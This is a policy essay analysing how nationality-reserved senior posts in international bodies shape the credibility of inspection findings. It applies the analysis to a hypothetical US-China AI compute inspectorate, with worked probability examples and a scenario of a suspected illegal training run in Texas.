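Much of the research on senior UN officials measures who gets the posts. In *Who Runs the International System?*, Novosad and Werker recorded the nationalities of the most senior Secretariat officials over sixty years and compared them with the characteristics of the officials' countries. Small, rich democracies, particularly the Nordic countries, were the most overrepresented. Investment in diplomacy was the most reliable predictor of senior posts. Economic output, military spending and foreign aid also helped, but less.

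Novosad and Werker call national control of the UN "remarkably sticky", which fits the NYU count of posts that nationals of the same state held repeatedly. They also found that American influence had declined, although the Secretariat remained more pro-American than the world at large. They treat officials' nationality as a sign of their sympathies, which is reasonable for describing the staff as a group. But they did not observe what officials did in office, so their findings do not show whether a state benefited from having its nationals in senior posts.

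*Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping* examines more than 200 civilian and military leaders of 24 missions between 1990 and 2017. It considers three possible reasons for an appointment: pleasing powerful states, rewarding contributions to the UN's work, and finding people with the right skills. A state's contributions helped its nationals get these jobs. The posts are therefore partly a reward for past contributions, so a state that contributes a lot and holds many posts may not be using them to gain anything more.

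The reserved posts at the UN raise the same difficulty. To show that they change decisions, a researcher would need to compare decisions under holders of different nationalities, as Gehring and Schneider did. The most strictly reserved posts are the hardest to study because a post that always goes to the same nationality offers no such comparison.

### The World Bank and Chinese-led agencies

Governments' representatives on the World Bank's board seem to secure more money for their countries. Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries with a seat on the board received about twice as much from the bank's main lending arm, or some $60 million extra. They thought boardroom culture explained this better than voting power. But board members openly represent governments, so the finding is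 weak evidence about staff who have sworn independence.

*Pleasing the Principal*, by Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan (2021), examines the conditions the World Bank attached to its loans. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN had to make fewer and easier reforms. Clark and Dolan found no evidence that these countries had traded votes for active American help. They suggest that staff, perhaps without realising it, designed programmes that would suit Washington. If so, the United States gets much of its influence from being the largest shareholder, through staff of every nationality. Clark and Dolan inferred this from the pattern of conditions and did not observe staff making the decisions, but the IMF evaluators' account of self-censorship is very similar.

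In 2020 Chinese nationals led four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, and American officials worried that Beijing would use them. Research on the subject consists mainly of case studies, which can easily mislead. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let Taiwan attend its assembly as a guest in 2013 under a French secretary-general, but did not invite it in 2016, when a Chinese national held the job. Taken alone, this looks like the effect of nationality.

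At the World Health Organization, by contrast, Taiwan's access did not depend on the director-general's nationality. Margaret Chan of Hong Kong, whom China had nominated, held the post while Taiwan attended the annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016. A government that Beijing considered hostile took office in Taiwan in 2016, and the invitations stopped in 2017, while Chan was still director-general. They did not resume under her Ethiopian successor. ICAO's Chinese head may have made it easier to exclude Taiwan, but China evidently could get the same result without a Chinese head.

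### Whether governments trust organisations more

The strongest statistical evidence that governments are more accepting of proposals when one of their nationals holds a senior post comes from the EU. In *Loose Ties or Strong Bonds?* (2016), Katharina Killermann studied votes in the Council, where member governments decide on the Commission's proposals. Governments were less likely to vote against a proposal from a commissioner who shared their nationality and political ties.

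This could mean that a government trusts its own commissioner. But the commissioner could also have written the proposal to suit the government, or known which objections to settle in advance. If the government votes yes because the text already favours it, reserving the post has gained its support by making the secretariat less independent. The study measured votes, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. An AI inspectorate would want the trust without the favourable text, and no study has shown that it can have one without the other.

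*Birds of a Feather?* (Mirko Heinzel and colleagues, 2021), a survey of senior civil servants in more than 100 countries, is less encouraging. The researchers asked how impartial the officials considered the IMF and the World Bank, and tested whether the answers were explained by a country's underrepresentation among staff or in votes, its alignment with the main shareholders or its economic ideas. They found substantial evidence that shared economic ideas mattered, but did not find that staffing had a comparable influence. The survey measured staffing in general, so one very visible deputy might matter more. It also asked for an overall impression, not a reaction to an adverse finding.

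The International Court of Justice provides rougher evidence, from disputes with higher stakes. By custom, each of the permanent five had a judge there for decades, apart from a gap for China between 1967 and 1985. States can accept the court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes with others that have done the same. France withdrew its acceptance after the court took up a case about French nuclear tests in 1973, and the United States withdrew after the court agreed in 1984 to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels. The French and American judges had dissented, but their governments withdrew anyway. Posner and de Figueiredo noted that by 2004 the United Kingdom was the only one of the five that still accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance.

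Britain lost its seat on the International Court of Justice in 2018, after most of the General Assembly preferred an Indian candidate, but it did not withdraw its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. This is a weak test of its commitment, because Britain has seldom had to defend a case brought on that basis. Russia lost its seat in 2024. Still, the few available examples do not suggest that having a judge on the court made a great power more willing to accept its jurisdiction.

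It seems to be an open question whether governments also pay more to organisations in which their nationals hold senior posts. A simple comparison would not answer it, because the money may come first and help to win the post, as the peacekeeping study suggests. A better study would track contributions before and after an official leaves unexpectedly, for example by dying or resigning. This would not work well for posts that stay reserved, because the replacement usually has the same nationality.

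### Arms-control findings

No published study appears to have measured whether an official's nationality changes arms-control findings. There are too few adverse findings to apply the methods used to study courts. Since 1991 the IAEA's Board has found six countries in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None of them had a national running the safeguards department, so these cases can't show how the department would handle a breach by its head's own country, which is the situation an AI inspectorate would have to worry about. The agency also keeps its working papers confidential, so a researcher who saw only the final reports would miss any finding that someone had softened or stopped.

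Clean reports are much more common, but when a state gets one after its own national worked on the case, an outsider cannot tell whether the official hid something or there was nothing to find. Court studies partly avoid this problem because other judges vote openly on the same evidence.

An inspectorate could run an experiment, though, by giving the same anonymised files to analysts of several nationalities, naming a different country as the source in each version, and comparing their conclusions. If some files contained known violations, the inspectorate would learn how often analysts miss them as well as how often they disagree. Analysts who knew they were being tested would probably take more care to be impartial, and their conclusions would not put anyone's career at risk. The results would therefore be more likely to understate bias under real pressure than to exaggerate it.

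## How a reserved post changes the credibility of findings

A reserved post can make findings against a state more credible, because people are more likely to believe a finding when an official biased toward that state has agreed to it. But the same official may also block true findings, which can make reports that clear the state less credible. Which effect matters more depends partly on why the state wanted the post.

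### Trading divisions or competing for them

Kleine (2013) argues in *Trading Control* that disagreement among member states can reduce a secretariat's freedom when the organisation deals with several subjects. Scholars of international organisations often assume the opposite, because states that disagree cannot combine to restrain the secretariat. Suppose one government wants the secretariat to treat state-owned companies leniently, while another cares mostly about consumer protection. Each can support the other on the subject it cares less about, and both do better than if they had opposed each other on every subject.

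Such a promise may not last. The second government might get its consumer rules and then lose an election to a party that wants a tough line on state-owned companies. Kleine argues that governments secure the bargain by giving each other informal control over the divisions they value most. If the first government has its own people in the division for state-owned companies, they can hold back a tougher policy even if the second government later wants one. On this theory, a reserved post enforces a trade, and it should go to a state with unusually strong interests in the subject.

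Kleine's main evidence comes from the European Commission. Germany and Britain, which paid more into the EU budget than they got back, dominated the budget department. Governments also tended to appoint politicians from their own party instead of technical experts, so expertise doesn't explain the pattern well. This evidence shows who held the posts, and Kleine infers the trade from it. The permanent five's posts at the UN are at least consistent with a trade, since each state has a different department.

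Urpelainen (2012), in *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats*, instead expects governments to compete for influence, spending resources to reward and punish officials. Some states may refuse to give the organisation any powers because they expect others to have too much influence over it. Urpelainen concludes that states can limit this influence only if a less influential state can credibly promise to compensate a more influential one.

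Whether governments trade influence or compete for it may depend on how much of each other's influence they can see. Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, argues that one state's influence need not harm another, but that a government will assume the worst if it can't tell how far its partners' influence goes. In 1967 the German agriculture ministry warned that France, Italy and the Netherlands kept in close touch with their nationals in the European Commission, and urged Germany to do the same. Commissioners competed in a similar way under Jacques Delors, the French president of the Commission from 1985 to 1995. His personal office consisted mostly of French nationals, and other commissioners strengthened their own offices in response. By 1989 the commissioners had more than 300 personal staff.

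### When both states want the findings division

Two states can trade control of divisions only if their priorities differ. Suppose one state values control of the findings division at 10 and control of the support divisions at 3, while a second state values them the other way round. Each can take its favourite and get 10. If both value findings at 10 and support at 3, one has to settle for 3 and also accept findings written under its rival's control.

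The loser could pay the winner to accept limits on its control, as in the compensation Urpelainen describes, but the winner would have to trust the loser to keep paying. The winner could instead compensate the loser, perhaps by covering more of the budget, but money would do little to protect the loser from a false accusation. The two states could also take turns, but whichever went second would have to trust the other to give up the division on time.

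The trade becomes possible again if the two states split the findings by country. Each state probably cares a great deal about findings on its own laboratories, so each could let the other's national control the findings about the other's country. The bargain could be stable, because either state could retaliate if the other broke it. It would protect both states from accusations and make the inspectorate useless. A veto for each side, as in Khrushchev's proposal for a three-member leadership, would have much the same effect. A state that feared its rival's cheating more than exposure of its own would reject the bargain, and might prefer to leave the findings division to nationals of other countries.

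Kleine cites a tacit agreement among WTO members that nobody chairs a committee on a subject in which their country has strong interests. For example, neither Australia nor Switzerland would expect to chair the agriculture committee. National delegates chair these committees, so this is only indirect evidence about the secretariat. Kleine suggests that the WTO's narrower scope and deeper divisions leave members less to exchange, or that its secretariat has too little discretion to be worth controlling. An AI inspectorate would also have a narrow scope, but its findings would be well worth controlling, so a contest over its posts is more likely than a harmless exchange of them.

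The Commission found a way to ease such contests. From the 1960s, a department's most senior civil servant normally had a different nationality from the commissioner, and the deputy had a different nationality from that civil servant. Kleine compares this with coalition governments, in which a junior minister from one party watches a senior minister from another. An inspectorate could give each state an official who reads the drafts but cannot block them. That might reassure both governments, though each would also learn a lot about the other's laboratories.

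### Why a friend's bad news is believable

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, found that when advice may be wrong, it can be rational to consult advisers who share one's leanings, even if their advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear. Such advisers would probably approve anyway, so their approval reveals little, but an objection is unexpected and therefore more informative. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

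When an official signs an adverse finding against his own country, his compatriots have reason to think that the evidence was strong, because they expected him to defend the country. They learn very little from his signature on a report that clears the country, because he would have wanted to sign it anyway.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) extended the argument to mediators. In its model, a government must decide how much to demand without knowing whether its opponent would fight. A mediator has imperfect evidence about this. If the mediator says that the opponent will fight, the government lowers its demands and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about peace, or who favours the opponent, will therefore give this warning whatever the evidence, so the government has no reason to believe it. But a mediator who shares the government's aims wants it to get more, and would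 encourage a larger demand if the opponent seemed unlikely to fight. The government can therefore believe that mediator's warning.

The mediator must not be too biased, however. In an earlier version of the article, Kydd (2002) shows that an extreme partisan, whom he calls "more royalist than the king", would encourage a large demand even when the government, with the same evidence, would prefer a smaller one. Similarly, an official who would never sign a finding against his own country adds no credibility, because people learn nothing about the evidence from his refusal.

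Kydd illustrates the model with two wars. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe it, and Haig later wrote that his sympathy had been with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept a settlement over Kosovo. Kydd attributes this to Russia's closeness to Serbia, but NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks by then, which may also have been why Milosevic gave in. Kydd also notes that another scholar doubts that Russia still shared Milosevic's aims.

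A neutral party can sometimes be credible too. Kydd mentions mediators who want to keep a reputation for honesty, and experts who advise on facts that both sides are unsure about. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying, because their press is more likely to find out. An inspectorate that issues many findings could build a reputation for honesty without help from a national of the accused state.

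In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd found that a mediator trying to persuade two parties to trust each other is ineffective if biased towards one side. A reputation for honesty can make up for only a limited amount of bias. A clean report is also supposed to build trust between rivals, so an official who favours the inspected country is the wrong person to vouch for one, even though that official's signature adds the most credibility to an adverse finding.

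### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how sign-off changes what people can learn from a report. Suppose the chance of a violation is 20 per cent, inspectors detect 80 per cent of violations, and they accuse an innocent state 5 per cent of the time.

In 1,000 inspections there are then 200 violations and 800 innocent cases. Inspectors detect 160 of the violations and miss 40. They falsely accuse 40 of the innocent cases and clear the other 760. So 160 of the 200 adverse findings are right (80 per cent), and 40 of the 800 clean reports are wrong (5 per cent).

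Now suppose that a national of the inspected state must sign off on adverse findings. He blocks half of the true accusations (80 of 160) and 90 per cent of the false ones (36 of 40), and the inspectorate issues a clean report each time. That leaves 84 adverse findings, of which 80, or about 95 per cent, are right. Of the 916 clean reports, 120, or about 13 per cent, are wrong, because inspectors missed 40 violations and he blocked the findings on another 80.

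| Report | Violations | Innocent cases | Total | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding, no review | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Clean report, no review | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| Adverse finding, with sign-off | 80 | 4 | 84 | 95% |
| Clean report, with sign-off | 120 | 796 | 916 | 13% |

Adverse findings become more credible only because the official can tell true accusations from false ones fairly well. He lets through 50 per cent of the true accusations and 10 per cent of the false ones, which raises the odds that a published adverse finding is right fivefold, from 4:1 to 20:1. If he blocked half of each without looking at the evidence, the inspectorate would lose half its true findings, and the adverse findings it published would be no more credible than before, still right 80 per cent of the time.

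Clean reports lose reliability much more easily. If the official still stopped 36 false accusations but blocked more than one of the 160 true ones, clean reports would be less reliable than they were without him. Rivals of the inspected state depend on clean reports, so they bear most of the harm from his sign-off.

### The break-even rule

Making findings more believable might still be worth some lost findings. Let a0 be the share of true adverse findings that the intended audience accepts without the official's review, and a1 the share of those he signs that it accepts. Let b be the share of true findings he blocks. Without him, the audience accepts a0 of all the true findings. With him, the inspectorate publishes 1 − b of them and the audience accepts a1 of those, which makes (1 − b) × a1. Sign-off raises the number of accepted true findings only if

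(1 − b) × a1 > a0, or b < 1 − a0/a1.

If the reserved post raises acceptance from 40 to 80 per cent, the number of accepted findings rises only if the official blocks fewer than half of the true ones. In the example he blocks exactly half, so the number stays at 64, which is 40 per cent of 160 findings without him and 80 per cent of 80 with him. But clean reports become less reliable, so the inspectorate is worse off in that respect.

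| Acceptance without sign-off (a0) | Acceptance with sign-off (a1) | Share of true findings he can block before sign-off stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 95% | 16% |

The last row applies to an audience that knows how accurate the inspectors are and accepts findings in proportion. For these people, the official's review adds so little credibility that it is worthwhile only if he blocks few true findings. Acceptance will double only among people who distrust the inspectors. For example, someone who thinks the inspectors accuse the state in 30 per cent of the cases where it is innocent should expect an unreviewed finding to be right only 40 per cent of the time. If that person also trusts the official to stop 90 per cent of false accusations, the figure for a reviewed finding rises to 77 per cent. Sign-off is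 therefore most useful when people strongly distrust the inspectorate, and it loses most of its value once the inspectorate has earned a good reputation.

The rule also doesn't account for the official cutting false accusations from 40 to 4, which an innocent government would value highly. A state deciding whether to join may care more about that reduction than about how many true findings its own public would accept.

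### Who learns anything from the endorsement

Kydd's mediator tells a government something it does not know, but a government that has cheated already knows it has. The signature of one of its nationals on a finding therefore can't change its beliefs about the facts. The signature could change the government's behaviour only by influencing other people, such as legislators, voters or allies who were unsure whom to believe. It matters more in countries where those people can put pressure on the government. But if a private company broke the rules without the government's knowledge, the government too may learn something from an official it trusts.

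A government can also disown its national by claiming that he gave in to foreign pressure or never really represented the country. Suppose this works half the time, and that acceptance then falls back from 80 to 40 per cent. Average acceptance of the findings he signs is then 60 per cent, and once he blocks a third of the true findings, requiring his sign-off no longer increases the number that are accepted.

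A government will find it harder to disown an official it chose itself. Britain could have dismissed an adverse finding from Martin Griffiths, whom it had not nominated for his UN post, more easily than one from its own nominee. But a government with a free choice will tend to pick someone who blocks findings against it. An official can also become less loyal to his government over time. *Unintended Agency Problems* (Bradford, Gadinis and Linos, 2018) argues that states demand leading posts for their nationals to protect themselves from other states, but that staff from many countries then develop loyalties that cross borders. Such an official would probably block fewer true findings, but people at home might no longer see him as one of their own.

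The official's colleagues would also adapt to his presence. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows that a leader may do better without a loyal adviser, because excluding that adviser can keep a better-informed but biased one truthful. Inspectors might similarly exaggerate findings in their drafts if they expected the official to tone them down, or stop pursuing cases he was likely to block.

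The inspected state might adapt too, by cheating more often, since the chance that a violation leads to a published finding has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. If it cheated in 30 per cent of cases instead of 20, just over 20 per cent of clean reports would be wrong. But adverse findings would be right 97 per cent of the time, so anyone who judged the inspectorate only by the accuracy of its published accusations would think it was improving.

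### Sign-off and written dissent

The official's agreement can be informative even if he cannot block findings. The inspectorate could give him a right of written dissent, publishing each finding with any reasons he gives for disagreeing. If he dissented from exactly the findings he would have blocked, the 84 findings without a dissent would be right 95 per cent of the time, as under sign-off. Readers would also see the 116 findings from which he dissented, of which 80 (69 per cent) would be right. Clean reports would be as reliable as they would be without his review.

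The next table compares the three arrangements on the assumption that the audience accepts 40 per cent of unreviewed findings, 80 per cent of those the official endorses and 20 per cent of those he dissents from.

| In 1,000 inspections | No review | Sign-off | Written dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True adverse findings published | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| True findings the audience accepts | 64 | 64 | 80 |
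| False findings published | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| False findings the audience accepts | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| Clean reports that hide a violation | 5% | 13% | 5% |

Requiring the official's sign-off protects an innocent state better than letting the official attach a dissent, because a false accusation can still do harm with a dissent attached. Allowing dissent does at least as well on the other measures, as long as the official opposes the same findings under both arrangements.

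The official would probably dissent more often than he would block. A dissent stops nothing, so his government may expect one every time, whereas blocking a well-supported finding would be much more serious. If the audience accepts 20 per cent of findings that carry a dissent, written dissent leaves more true findings accepted than no review does, as long as he opposes fewer than two-thirds of them. National judges at the International Court of Justice sided with their home state more than two-thirds of the time, though some of those votes must have been right. An official who dissented that often could leave fewer true findings accepted than if he had no role. But people would eventually learn to ignore dissents that came every time, and acceptance would drift back towards 40 per cent.

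The calculation leaves out another disadvantage of sign-off. Colleagues who need the official's signature may weaken a finding to get it, and the published version will then carry his endorsement but omit the most damaging part. An official who can only dissent can argue for the same changes, but his colleagues can publish without his agreement, so they have less reason to give in.

An endorsement of a clean report is believable when it comes from a rival. Suppose that a national of a rival state dissents from 60 per cent of the clean reports that hide a violation and from 20 per cent of the correct ones. She would endorse 624 of the 800 clean reports in the example without sign-off, and 16 of those 624, or 2.6 per cent, would hide a violation. If the reports needed her sign-off instead, she would hold up the other 176, including 152 on states that had done nothing wrong.

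## American and Chinese posts in an AI inspectorate

The United States and China have begun to talk to each other about AI accidents, but no international body has the right to inspect an AI laboratory in either country.

### The US–China dialogue and the Shanghai organisation

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Xi visited Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same steps and said the next talks would be in November, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The White House did not set a date for opening the channel or define which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας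 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough and that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions a few days earlier. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Beijing wants the UN to have the central role, according to a spokesman (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for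 global governance*).

The incident channel would be very different from an inspectorate, because each government would report its own incidents and nobody else would check the reports. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a China specialist, who thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Those staff would openly work for Washington or Beijing. If the two countries later built an inspectorate from the channel, national officials would already be running it, and negotiators would have to decide how many neutral staff to add.

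On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that the founders come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States is not one of them. Xinhua lists the organisation's aims as cooperation and global governance, with no mention of inspections. If it ever took up inspections, the United States would be asking for a post in a body that China founded and hosts.

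### The UN's scientific panel and the American vote

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a rough test of whether giving countries seats wins their acceptance. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarise research on civilian AI. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. A June 2025 draft on the United Nations website included the nationality limit, but a July draft dropped it and kept only the limit on affiliation. That would have allowed any number of Americans with different employers.

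The United States and China each have two members on the United Nations panel, the maximum allowed. *Panel Members* lists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both professors at American universities, and Haitao Song and Jian Wang from China. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business.

The UN General Assembly founded its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. When the panel's 40 proposed members came up for approval on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact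 of artificial intelligence* reports that China voted in favour.

Both countries had two seats on the scientific panel and they voted differently, so the seats cannot explain the votes. The United States objected to the UN working on AI at all. At the same meeting, it let the Assembly appoint an American, Paul Hanna, without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects the UN itself. The panel is only loosely comparable to an inspectorate, because its members do not represent governments or judge them. But a government that rejects a panel of scientists that includes two of its nationals is unlikely to accept inspectors just because it gets a deputy's post.

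The panel still published a preliminary report on 1 July, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A body that summarises published research doesn't need American approval to work, but inspectors need it to enter an American data centre.

Members' nationalities may also be a poor guide to their ties to a country. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce are nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Another four, from Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, teach at American universities. So at least ten members work for American employers, though two are American. China could reasonably complain about this, and a limit on nationality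 would not prevent it.

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes that they wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. China usually negotiates alongside the developing countries at the UN, so it might insist on naming its own deputy in an inspectorate.

### A draft treaty that puts both governments in charge

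*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The draft gives control to the American and Chinese governments through an Executive Council, which at first consists only of those two countries and sets policy by consensus. Each member can veto decisions of the technical body that verifies compliance. The Council appoints and can recall that body's director-general, whose four-year term can be renewed once. The article on governance does not reserve this job, or those of the division heads, for any nationality. Such a rule is hardly necessary, because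 both governments must agree to the director-general's appointment and either can block a second term.

Nationality matters more at the data centres. The draft regulates training runs, the computations that produce or change an AI model, by their size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from inspectors who represent the United States and China and are physically present, and either country's inspectors can refuse.

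This arrangement resembles Khrushchev's three-member leadership without the neutral member, but a refusal has the opposite effect. Disagreement makes the system stricter under this draft because a training run cannot start if an inspector withholds approval, whereas a deputy who withholds sign-off from a finding lets the violator escape.

The draft also has a veto of the lenient kind, because the Council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, and it decides by consensus. As that article is worded, China could stop a challenge inspection in China. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each government continue its own intelligence gathering, so Washington could still make accusations based on its own evidence. Other countries would then have to decide whether to believe Washington, which is the situation an independent inspectorate should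 prevent.

### What is different about AI

Unlike the nuclear powers at the IAEA, the United States and China would be the main inspected states. They also have most of the people who understand frontier AI, so an inspectorate could keep both countries' nationals out of the top jobs but would struggle to do without them in lower posts.

AI secrets are also easier to steal than nuclear ones. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A nuclear inspector may learn how an enrichment plant works but cannot take the plant away. Scher and colleagues would give the technical body the code and data for every monitored run, and copies of the model on request. Their draft provides for access logs and forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but they still list leaks among the proposal's risks.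 An American or Chinese company would worry more about a senior official who could authorise exceptions to these rules than about any on-site inspector.

Someone reviewing a finding needs to know how much computation took place, when and on which chips, but seldom needs access to the model's weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines checks on the chips, checks outside them and methods that rely on people, including whistleblowers. A biased deputy has much less room to dispute a measurement that colleagues can repeat than a whistleblower's account.

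Violations can also happen quickly. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At half their rated speed, 2,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and at the draft's 2025 price they would cost roughly $60 million. A deputy who asks for two more weeks of checking could therefore give the company time to finish training its model. Inspectors might still prove the violation afterwards if the logs survived, but the company would already have the model.

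### A suspected training run in Texas

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a company in Texas has secretly started one. The inspectorate has sales records for undeclared chips, figures for a warehouse's electricity use and a message from an employee. This evidence suggests a violation but doesn't prove one. The chips would need around three megawatts, but many factories use that much, and the company might only be running existing models, which the treaty allows. The federal government may know nothing about the run.

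The director has to open a case, get inspectors into the building, have the staff draft a finding, and publish it. The US government can obstruct the inspectors' visit no matter who runs the inspectorate. The table shows what an American deputy, if there is one, could do inside the organisation.

| Stage | Support post | Right of written dissent | Joint sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | May notice money and staff moving | May hear of it, unless the rules delay notice | May hear of it, unless the rules delay notice |
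| Inspection | Can slow travel and equipment | Can argue about what to examine | Can hint that a wider search will cost the signature |
| Draft finding | Does not see it | Can object and suggest changes | Can demand changes |
| Publication | No role | Can attach a dissent | Can prevent it |

### No American or Chinese national at the top

If the director is Brazilian, say, and the deputies are from Kenya and Switzerland, the American and Chinese governments each benefit mainly because the other has no senior official there. The company in Texas does not have to worry that a senior Chinese official is reading about its methods. But Washington gets no early warning, and the inspectorate has no senior American who might recognise an innocent explanation for the electricity use.

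Only the director has to approve a finding and can block it, so governments would concentrate their pressure on the director. Leaks would probably come from lower-ranking staff, because many of the analysts who can read training logs will be American or Chinese, or will hope to work for a company in one of those countries.

Staff have no American deputy to avoid, but the director may start to rely on an informal American adviser for technical judgement and contacts in Washington. China would then have much the same complaint as Moscow had about Hammarskjöld's advisers on the Congo. If the director does without such an adviser and publishes the findings, the company can say that no senior official understood the American industry. This would be a weak answer to good measurements, but it might persuade people who could not judge them.

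### Support posts only

An American might be in charge of management and a Chinese official in charge of training programmes for member states. Both governments get rank, some patronage and a place in senior meetings, but no protection from a false accusation. This arrangement therefore suits a government that cares more about status than about what inspectors might conclude.

The American deputy cannot change the finding directly. But if she sees a request for six flights to Dallas and some forensic equipment, she knows enough to warn Washington. A few hours' notice might be enough for the company to delete its logs. She could also delay the trip by questioning its cost until it was too late for the inspection to matter.

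Control of the computers would be a bigger danger in an AI inspectorate than at the IAEA, because nearly all the evidence in an AI case is digital, and whoever runs the servers might be able to read it or lose it. The IAEA's separate network for safeguards files is a start. An AI inspectorate should probably also move computer security and emergency travel money out of the management department, although this would make the management post less attractive to Washington.

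Inspectors could hide the purpose of the Texas trip by booking it as part of a routine tour, but this would work only for a while. If the head of management repeatedly discovered that colleagues were concealing trips from her, she would complain, and her government probably would too.

### Deputies who can dissent in writing

Here both deputies read the draft and can attach objections, but the director may publish it regardless. The American deputy can catch an honest mistake, such as missing that the company declared the run under a subsidiary's name. The Chinese deputy can check that nobody has suppressed a case against an American company. In the invented figures used earlier, more true findings were published and accepted under this arrangement than under sign-off.

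A deputy could still delay the finding by asking for time to write the dissent, so the rules need a deadline, perhaps three days in an urgent case. The rules also need to set when the deputies are told about a case. An American deputy who heard about it before the inspectors arrived could warn Washington. To prevent this, the director could open the case without telling either deputy and show them the evidence only after the inspectors had secured it.

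The Chinese deputy creates a different risk. The draft may describe how the company trains its models, and he could pass that on to Beijing. The inspectorate could black out those passages, but the more evidence it withheld from the deputies, the less convincing their agreement would be. A reasonable compromise would be a supervised reading room, where the deputies could read everything relevant except the weights and take away only what they remembered.

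Staff might respond by settling the difficult questions in conversation before writing a draft. The deputies would then see a document with the doubts removed, and the inspectorate would have a poor record of how it reached its conclusion. The director could prevent this by giving both deputies the inspectors' original notes, but that would increase the risk of leaks.

### Joint sign-off

If both deputies must approve each finding, both governments have strong protection against a false accusation. A government that distrusts the inspectors may accept this arrangement more readily than any other, but it is also the easiest to abuse.

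The American deputy can stall a case without openly refusing to pursue it. She can ask for another interview or a second reading of the chip logs, and within two weeks the training run is over. The Chinese deputy would normally want to publish a finding against an American company. But if the inspectorate also had an open case in China, the two deputies could agree to let both cases lapse, and outsiders might never learn that either existed.

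Governments with a stake in a report are slow to approve it, even when no one is accused of wrongdoing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs governments to approve its summaries, and Oweke writes that politics has made getting that approval increasingly difficult.

Blocked findings are also likely to leak. An inspector who believes a deputy has suppressed a true finding may give it to a newspaper or China. The public would then get the accusation without the full evidence, and Washington could dismiss it as propaganda. More cautious staff might instead avoid the word "finding". The director could tell members that the inspectorate was "unable to verify" how the company used the warehouse, and argue that this statement needed no signature.

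The founders could make this workaround official. For instance, they could require the director to publish the measurements without a conclusion if either signature is still missing after ten days. This would remove much of the danger of a veto, but a government that had joined to get a veto would oppose it.

### Limits on the person who holds the post

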